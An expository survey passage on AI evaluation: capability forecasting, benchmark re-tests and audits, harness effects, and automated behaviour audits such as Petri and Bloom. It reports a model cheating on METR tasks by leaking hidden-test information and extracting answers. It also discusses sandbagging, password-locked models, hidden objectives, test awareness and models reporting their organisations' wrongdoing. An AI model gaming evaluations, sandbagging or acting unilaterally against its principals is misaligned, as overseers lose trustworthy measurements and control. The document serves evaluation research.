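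There is also less evidence about forecasting the abilities that matter most in today's models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier methods had not been tested on graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming.

### Abilities that have no test

Every method described here requires a specific test. Bhagia and colleagues needed the text of the test's correct answers, Snell and colleagues needed training examples, and Ruan and colleagues needed other models' scores. With the relevant data, a developer can forecast a score fairly well if small models already do better than chance on the test. If they don't, the developer can sometimes forecast when models will begin to succeed. These forecasts can't identify abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

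The pretraining loss is an average over everything a model learns to predict. If a new ability reduces the loss by 2 on one token in a million, the average falls by 0.000002, which is far too little to notice, even if a safety team would urgently want to know about the ability. A developer can therefore predict the loss almost perfectly without knowing what the model will be able to do. *Predict before you train* (2026) makes a similar distinction in particle physics. It links compute to loss and loss to performance on two benchmarks, so that physicists can estimate the budget for a desired result, but warns that loss alone may not predict performance on new physics questions.

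Wei and colleagues suggested looking for future abilities among tasks that no model could yet do, such as the dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest models scored no better than chance. This gives forecasters candidates to consider, but only among tasks that someone has already written down. They also thought that researchers probably did not know all the tasks that existing models could perform when prompted.

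A laboratory that has set a capability threshold and has a test for it can try to forecast whether its next model will cross that threshold. It cannot do this for a danger that nobody has yet described, so it has to search the trained model. Once a search has found an ability, evaluators can write a test for it, and the laboratory can then try to forecast the next model's score.

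## Re-tests and audits of published scores

Forecasters treat published scores as facts and extrapolate from them, but those scores can mislead too. Outsiders can check a score without knowing how the developer trained the model. They can write new questions by the same method and see whether the model scores as well on them, look for errors in the original questions, or recalculate the result under different rules.

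### Fresh tests built to the same recipe

Education researchers used re-tests long before machine learning researchers did. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement* (1991), Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues studied a large American school district that pressed its schools to raise scores on a standardised test. When the district switched to another publisher's test, the average mathematics score of its third-graders fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next four years. The researchers then gave the old test to some pupils, who scored about half a school year lower on it than on the new one. Much of the gain seems to have been specific to whichever test the teachers were preparing for.

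Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs, had crowd workers check the labels, as ImageNet's makers had done, and ran existing models on the new test. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking barely changed, and the models that did best on the old test lost slightly less than the others. This suggests that the drop wasn't caused by developers testing against the same images for years, since that should have made the newest models lose the most.

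A more likely cause was how the team picked its photographs. For each one, it recorded the share of workers who agreed that the picture showed the named object. Accuracy fell by about 12 points on average when the team matched this share to the original test, but rose by about 2 points when it kept only the pictures with the highest agreement. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that some pictures had won high agreement by luck because so few workers judged each one, which made the matched test harder than it looked. After they corrected for this, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

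Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues described a similar re-test for language models, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers produced about 1,200 new school mathematics problems to match the difficulty of GSM8K. This time the drop in scores varied by developer. The worst drops were about 8 points, and several families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. If the new test had simply been harder, models with similar GSM8K scores should have lost similar amounts. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to drop more, which suggests that some had partly memorised it.

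Chance can produce a drop as well. If a model's true accuracy is p on both tests, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so at an accuracy of 80% the standard error is about 1.6 points. About one model in twenty would then move by more than 3 points in one direction or the other without any overfitting. A drop that recurs across a whole family is therefore much better evidence than a drop in one model.

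A re-test of this kind cannot detect training on the test task, because such training raises both scores alike. To detect it, an evaluator has to change how the test is made, as Tülu 3's team did when it wrote new kinds of constraint for IFEval-OOD.

### Choosing which scores to publish

Before a score can be re-tested, someone has usually chosen to publish it over others. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this choice on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard that LMArena compiles from its users' votes. They acknowledge that several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete there. They combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

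The leaderboard gives each model a score such that, leaving ties aside, a model with a lead of D points should win a share of the votes equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

LMArena let providers enter unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names, look at the scores and release only the variant they preferred. Singh and colleagues found 27 variants from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google in the first three months of that year, and none from academic laboratories. In their simulation, picking the best of several variants raised the published score, but they report the gain as about 100 points with 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points with 20 in another.

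LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depend on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena is right. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 19 points if the standard deviation is 10 and 94 points if it is 50. LMArena puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive after release.

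That estimate is close to what luck alone would produce. By a rough calculation, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. New votes correct this error but do not remove a real difference between variants, such as a style of answering that voters like. LMArena sees finding the best variant as part of a good benchmark's purpose, but the variant that wins the most votes may not be the best one for other work.

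Meta customised a version of Llama 4 Maverick for human preference and submitted it to LMArena's leaderboard. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that it would add the publicly released version and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. However many votes the customised version received, users could not have learned from its score how the released version performed.

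In a small experiment on the live site, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a vision model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replies, correctly, that the confidence intervals of roughly 20 points either way overlap. Since the copies were the same model, the difference must be noise. But a provider that can publish the higher of two such scores still gains from that noise, by about 6 points on average here. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

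A provider that enters more variants also receives more of the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits elsewhere. LMArena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts and that a language model judges the answers. ArenaHard scores closely track Arena scores across existing models, but that correlation may not hold after training aimed at one of the two tests. The experiment therefore does not establish how much a provider would gain on the Arena leaderboard.

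The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could enter as many variants as the site had room for. For providers that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it promised to mark the score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every variant's score and to limit the number of variants. Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for not addressing the incentive to submit dozens of models and show only the best. Provisional marks deal with the luck in a score, but publishing every variant would also let readers see how many the provider had chosen from.

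### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Some tests contain questions on which correct answers are marked wrong. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove such questions from SWE-bench by having software engineers review 1,699 of its problems, and kept 500 as "SWE-bench Verified". By early 2026, progress on this set had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit to find out whether the slowdown was due to the models or the questions.

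At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the solution that the description did not mention. For example, one project's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never named, so most correct solutions would crash before the test began. In 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

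OpenAI audited the problems where faults were most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If correct solutions fail on all of these and the other problems are sound, a model that has never seen the answers can score at most about 84%. The leading models were already scoring close to that.

OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of the problems, in up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not spell out, and in its reasoning the model recalled the software version that had introduced it.

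The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the task doesn't state, a programmer who solves the problem independently fails, while one who remembers the original fix passes. As scores approach the ceiling, more of the remaining differences between models may therefore come from memory. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added overall, and a model that can recall some fixes did not necessarily rely on memory for every task it solved. OpenAI's evidence is still enough reason to treat small gains near 80% as uninformative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page.

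OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and OpenAI had found fewer signs of contamination in it. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. The agents' review, in which a researcher made the final decision, classed 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) as broken, and the engineers classed 249 (34.1%) as broken.

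These numbers imply that models were passing broken tasks. If 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and nothing else would score 65.9%, so at least 14 points of the 80.3% came from broken ones. On the agents' count it would be at least 8 points. Lenient tests explain some of these passes, because the engineers judged them to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks, and an incomplete solution can pass them. Models may also guess an unstated requirement correctly from the surrounding code. But some passes may again have come from memory, and OpenAI does not separate these explanations.

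Errors occur in questions written by experts as well as in those that developers collect automatically from old software projects. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, most of which are private. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12 the following month, a total of 42% of the set. In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected 12 and removed 7 of the original 50.

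If each of those 19 errors had caused the grader to reject a correct answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on Tier 4. The actual effect depends on the errors, but scores did rise after the correction, while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. As with the rebuilt ImageNet test, the old version was less misleading for comparing models than for judging how close they were to solving every problem.

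Keeping the problems private stopped outsiders from training on the answers, but also from reporting these errors. It did not keep out every developer, since OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Both organisations used AI to search for faults, which should make such audits cheaper. A test designer could now run one before anyone reports a score.

### Harnesses and rules about cheating

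Even with sound questions, an evaluator has to choose a harness, the software that passes information between a model and a test and controls what the model can remember or use. ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles, shows how much this choice can matter. The model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

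OpenAI was surprised when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two causes. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with automatic summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's engineers estimate that the average human tester scored 48%.

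OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score and went looking for a better set-up after seeing a low one. In its favour, the two settings were the ones it already used in ChatGPT and its coding product. A second result also supports the explanation. For the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested the new model on games it does not publish. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives results for its own standard harness, which lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write, and for a "Provider Adapter" with the same two features that OpenAI had recommended:

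| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six settings. The choice of setting hardly affects scores with the adapter, which are all above 96%. Scores with the standard harness vary widely and do not rise consistently with more reasoning, since the model did better with no reasoning than with a little.

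ARC Prize uses the two harnesses to measure different things. The standard one compares models from different companies under the same conditions. The adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer gets. ARC Prize plans to publish both scores, clearly labelled. The labels matter because scores from different harnesses can be mixed up. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. Part of that gap came from the change of harness. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

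Other models may gain as much. The makers of Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, claim 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their harness, compared with an official 30.16%. This is a company's own result for its own product, and part of such a score can come from the harness rather than the model if the harness's designers build in knowledge of the games.

Scoring rules can change a result even when the attempts stay the same. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

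When METR (2026) applied this to GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

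| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. The rule existed before this result, so METR could not have chosen it to make this model look weak. The 11.3-hour figure may still understate what the model can do, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly, but counting cheating as success overstates it.

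Discarding the attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which ignores outputs when the model was not trying to do the task. But it left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks, which determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A better estimate would need new runs in which the shortcuts no longer work. METR notes that the wording of its instructions may also have affected how often the model cheated.

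### Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, the OpenAI co-founder, who now runs another laboratory, offered an explanation for models that score well and then disappoint in use. He argued that developers did not have to choose their pretraining data carefully because they used everything, but that for reinforcement learning they have to choose the environments, meaning the tasks and the programs that score them. He suspects that they take inspiration from evaluations, perhaps unintentionally, because they want good scores at release. If models also generalise poorly, this could explain why their economic effect lags behind their test results.

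Sutskever compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel expect the second student to have the better career.

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, describes a similar process in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, where he writes that "training on the test set is a new art form." A benchmark's answers must be checkable, so almost any benchmark can also supply rewards for RLVR or serve as a pattern for synthetic training data. He says laboratory teams build training environments similar to the benchmarks, and the models become strong in those areas but not in general.

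This is informed testimony, but neither man presents measurements. Sutskever qualifies his description of other companies' practices with "from what I hear" and offers his explanation as a possibility. They claim both that developers build training tasks with benchmarks in mind and that the resulting gains do not carry over. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily support the other.

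Developers sometimes document their own training on the test task. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) automatically generated 1,535 tasks in which an agent works through a computer's command line. They based each task's structure on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of such work, and avoided contamination by removing material that overlapped with their tests. A stronger model then worked through the tasks, and they trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the 2,852 best records of its work.

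The model also improved on benchmarks other than the one whose format Zou and colleagues had borrowed. It gained 14.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, 11.7% on AutomationBench, which tests office automation, and 11.3% on VitaBench. They report improvements on all 12 benchmarks they tested, including ones for general reasoning. They chose those benchmarks themselves, and imitating a stronger model may teach skills that reinforcement learning would not. Still, the result is evidence against a strong version of the claim, in which training on tasks similar to a benchmark's improves little except the score on that benchmark.

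GPT-6 Astra's result on unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games is evidence of the same kind. The model used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and OpenAI could not have trained it on the solutions to those games, as a developer could with SWE-bench. However, ARC Prize had published 25 example games, so developers knew the format and could have prepared using similar games.

Testing AI tools on real work is a harder check than a benchmark score. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI tools. The leading models at the time already resolved about half or more of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The finding is now dated. METR's follow-up in early 2026 pointed toward a speed-up, but METR considered the estimate unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted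 to do tasks without AI.

In another METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers also reject some human fixes. This shows that "resolves 80% of issues" overstates how much finished work the same models would deliver. It does not establish a limit on what the agents can do, because they had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

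Neither study shows that training toward benchmarks caused the gap. Maintainers care about readable code and a project's conventions, which automated tests mostly don't check, so a model could pass the tests and fail the review because of the tests' limited coverage, even if nobody had aimed it at SWE-bench. To test Sutskever's explanation, researchers would need to train similar models with and without benchmark-like environments and compare them on real work, much as the BETR experiments compared models aimed at different suites. The forum review *AI in 2025* describes that year's apparent progress as an unknown mixture of general improvement, contamination and training aimed at benchmarks, which is still a fair description of the evidence.

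There are signs that mathematicians are using AI in their research, outside of tests. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may reflect greater willingness to admit AI use, and an acknowledgement does not show how useful the AI was. But a good FrontierMath score gives mathematicians little reason to credit a tool with a substantial contribution to their work.

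*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that Epoch introduced in September 2026. It consists of 68 significant problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, using Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No answer can have leaked into the training data if nobody had found one. A correct solution is also useful in its own right. However, developers can still train models on similar proofs, and once someone publishes a solution, later models may learn it from their training data.

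## Evaluations that search for abilities nobody specified

Re-tests and audits, like forecasts, need an existing test. Evaluators have to search for abilities that no test covers, and their search methods differ mainly in who or what chooses the tasks.

### Tasks that people choose

The simplest way to search for unspecified abilities is to run a very large battery of tests, such as BIG-Bench in the early 2020s, and look for unexpected scores. But this can only find them on tasks that one of the battery's contributors thought of.

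Experts can instead question a model freely, following up odd answers and dropping lines of questioning that lead nowhere. It is hard to know how much they miss, because nobody has a list of what there was to find. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic got around this by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asking teams of researchers who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Researchers now commonly test search methods, including automated ones, by planting a known answer.

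Psychologists who study animals have a similar problem, since they cannot explain a test to their subjects. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) borrowed these psychologists' methods for a competition between AI agents. Each agent was a sphere that could move, turn and push objects to reach food in a simulated arena. Good animal experiments follow three rules. The animal must already have the basic skills that the task takes for granted, such as moving and recognising shapes. Success must require the ability under study. The experimenter must remove other ways of succeeding, such as following a smell through a maze.

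The organisers wrote 300 tests of this kind and kept them secret until the end, but let entrants train their agents in the arena however they liked. At the time, developers usually trained an agent on many mazes and tested it on others from the same source. Beyret and colleagues point out that an animal researcher would consider this a flaw, because the interesting question is how the animal behaves in a type of maze it has never met. The organisers still chose which abilities to test, so only the entrants faced tests they hadn't foreseen. ARC Prize's unpublished games apply the same idea to current models.

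Ordinary users search more widely than any evaluator. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) mentions two well-known failures of the kind people find by trying things out: miscounting the letter r in "strawberry" and misjudging whether 0.9 or 0.11 is bigger. Users also encounter rare behaviour. Something that happens once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of a few hundred, but should appear about ten times in a million. However, users choose what to ask and rarely record whether the answer was right, so their conversations are better for finding an ability than for measuring it. Users also find abilities after release, which is late if the ability is dangerous.

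### Systems that invent their own tasks

Lu and colleagues automated this trial and error. In their method, a "scientist" model invents tasks for a "subject" model, which can be a copy of itself. The method repeats four steps:

1. Keep an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting, and show the scientist a random sample.
2. Have the scientist write a new kind of task as a Python program, with examples, instructions and a method of scoring. The scientist checks its work for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject does.
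3. Find the most similar tasks in the archive and ask the scientist whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, discard it.
4. Have the subject attempt the task several times. A program scores tasks with a single correct answer, and a GPT-4o judge scores the rest. Consistent success counts as a discovered capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

GPT-4o both proposed and attempted the tasks, and 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 of them at a cost of about 10 cents each. It solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About a fifth of its proposals still counted as new at the end, so the search had not run out of tasks.

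The researchers asked online survey participants experienced with language models to check the results. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on the answers agreed fairly well with the automatic scores, with an F1 of 0.86. F1 combines precision (the share of automatic passes that people also passed) with recall (the share of people's passes that also passed automatically). The automatic scoring was slightly lenient, so precision was lower than recall, and people rejected somewhat more than 14% of the answers it had passed.

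Agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where a surprising ability would be most interesting. The human verdicts are also least reliable there, since participants had at most two minutes for each task. The judge also marked some correct answers wrong. It failed GPT-4o for giving 1 and −2.5, the correct solutions of 2x² + 3x − 5 = 0.

Some of the published examples are also doubtful. In one listed success, the task is to write a sentence in Lojban, an invented language, but the printed answer is about Ithkuil, a different one. In a listed failure, the task is to make a cipher from colour words, but the printed answer uses animals. These answers may belong to other versions of the same tasks, in which case the cipher answer could be correct for the version it came from. Anyone relying on such a discovery should read the full exchange first.

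### Automated audits of behaviour

Other tools look for what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it is able to do. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) automates longer investigations of this kind.

A researcher starts with a "seed", a written description of a situation to explore. In one seed, the model being tested (the target) advises a wealth management firm and finds a file saying that it will get new instructions the next day to favour risky investments. An auditor model plays the user, invents software tools and makes up their results. If an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then picks out relevant quotations and scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as whether the target deceives the user. The researcher reads the most interesting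 transcripts and revises the seed.

Anthropic used 111 seeds to compare 14 models. It rotated five models through the roles of auditor and judge, because the choice of model affected the results. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. As an auditor, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target about 10% of the time. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, since they depend heavily on which seeds the researcher includes.

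A target may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In one of the first transcripts, the messages carried dates from 2024, which would look wrong to a model trained on later text. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a filter for implausible behaviour by the auditor and rewrote the seeds. On Claude models, these changes reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. They also made temptations less obvious, and some models seem to have missed them, which may partly explain any drop in bad actions in the new version.

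In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how hard it is to tell an audit from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. For reward hacking at least, the less realistic audits do not seem to have been badly misleading.

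Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a companion tool for measuring a behaviour that someone has already noticed. It has four stages:

1. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, with any example transcripts, and works out what to look for.
2. A model invents many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out.
3. A model plays the user in each scenario and simulates any tools, while the target responds.
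4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7.

The researchers scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's ranking of the transcripts was closest to theirs, with a correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes these models made, so a new judge might do worse.

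The researchers also planted ten quirks, such as flattery or growing enthusiasm, by giving a model special instructions. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour, but not that it would have found the quirks by itself, because the researchers specified which quirk to look for.

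The results also depend on which model plays the user. With GPT-5 in this role, the gap between the two models on growing enthusiasm was about 1 point, while with other models it was about 6. Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom where success depends on objective correctness, such as whether code works. Bloom is therefore better suited to evaluating behaviours than to evaluating most abilities.

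Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred the tool's development to an independent non-profit in May 2026. Anthropic says this will help people see the results as neutral. Petri's new version incorporates Bloom, so researchers can explore and measure with the same software.

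### Getting a model to show what it can do

A search may find nothing because the evaluator asked badly. METR's guidelines for elicitation try to reduce this risk by using two sets of tasks, a development suite for improving the set-up and a test suite for the final score. The evaluator first gives the model suitable tools and at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using them. The evaluator then sorts the remaining failures into three kinds:

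- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and are easy to fix. For example, the model refuses on ethical grounds, or a bug cuts off the instructions.
- "Real" failures have no obvious remedy, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- Trade-offs have a remedy that would help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of its budget.

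On the development suite, the evaluator fixes all the spurious failures and addresses the other major types, or at least the five most important if new ones keep appearing. On the test suite, the evaluator may still fix a spurious failure or count the attempt as a success, but real failures still count as failures. If the development score is much higher than the test score, the improvements may work only on the development tasks.

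When a repairable failure counts as a success, the score is an estimate of what someone could get out of the model with moderate effort, not of how it performs as released. METR presents the guidelines as informed guesses, and when it wrote them, it had not tested experimentally whether failures fall into these three kinds.

Fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompting misses, but it can also teach new ones, as in Wang and Heckel's results on mathematics. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Roger, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by hiding abilities that are known to exist. The method trains a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. An evaluator then tries to recover the ability without the password.

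A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to fully recover a password-locked ability. Fine-tuning on one locked ability could also unlock others, even those with different passwords. This is encouraging for evaluators, though restrictions created by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to remove with more fine-tuning. Roger also warns that the approach may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which people may be unable to supply once a model is better than they are.

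Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives further reasons for caution. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others. One of the test tasks is colluding with another AI system, and the model deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", on that task alone. Fine-tuning on the first five tasks may not remove the sandbagging, so a low score on collusion would be weak evidence that the model cannot collude.

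Imitating people can also make a model worse. On RE-Bench, a test of AI research, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did, so a model trained on human demonstrations might learn a strategy that suits it poorly. Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally, as in DeepSeek's training.

### False findings and failed searches

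Searching widely also produces false discoveries. Suppose an evaluator tests for 40 abilities that a model does not have, and each probe has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting success. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87.

Across 40 probes, each with a 5% chance of error, the evaluator should expect two false findings. Lowering each probe's chance of error to 0.125% (5% divided by 40) brings the risk of at least one false finding to just under 5%. The stricter standard will also miss more real abilities unless the evaluator runs more trials.

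A second round of testing is often a better remedy. Suppose that 2 of the 40 abilities are real, and that a probe detects a real ability 80% of the time. On average, the first round produces 1.6 true findings and 1.9 false ones, so a given finding is more likely to be false than true. If the evaluator retests only those findings, on new tasks with the same error rates, about 1.3 true findings and 0.1 false ones remain.

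This calculation assumes that the errors in the two rounds are unrelated. A judge model that overrates confident but wrong answers will overrate them again in the second round. The retest therefore needs new tasks and a different kind of scorer, such as a program or a human expert.

A search that finds no successes still limits how high a model's success rate could plausibly be. If the model succeeds with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest plausible success rate, which is roughly 3/n. After 300 failures, it is about 1%.

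A success rate below 1% can still matter. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing all 300 trials, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. As with pass@k, the right number of trials depends on how many attempts someone could make.

The trials also have to be independent. If an evaluator gives a model 30 tasks and lets it attempt each one ten times, the 300 attempts count as only 30 independent trials. If every attempt fails, the model might still be able to solve nearly 10% of tasks of that kind.

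Above all, the bound applies only to the conditions the evaluator sampled. A password-locked model could fail a task 300 times without the password and succeed every time with it. The 1% limit would then be correct only for prompts without the password. More trials without the password would not reveal the ability, but fine-tuning the model on a few examples might.

### From a discovery to a claim

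An evaluator who discovers an ability on one set of tasks can turn the discovery into a claim by writing down how to measure the ability and then testing it on new tasks. For example, the 17-clue riddle is only one puzzle. To claim that GPT-4o can solve riddles of this length, an evaluator would first fix the range of clues, the prompt, the number of attempts and the score that counts as success. A program could then generate 100 new riddles, each with a single solution, and check the answers without a judge model.

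If GPT-4o solved 80 of the 100, its true rate on such riddles would probably lie between about 72% and 88%. Changing a clue so that the solution changes would show whether the answers depend on the clues, as Harding and Sharadin's test for trying requires. Even then, the claim would cover only riddles from that program, not logical reasoning in general.

Anthropic used part of this process to study whistleblowing. While exploring with Petri, its researchers noticed models trying to report apparent wrongdoing by the fictional organisations they worked for. They read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, identified four factors that might affect reporting, and varied them in controlled scenarios with several models. Models reported more often when they acted autonomously, when the organisation's leaders were involved and when there was real wrongdoing. Dramatic remarks, such as a note that the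 regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect only on Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1.

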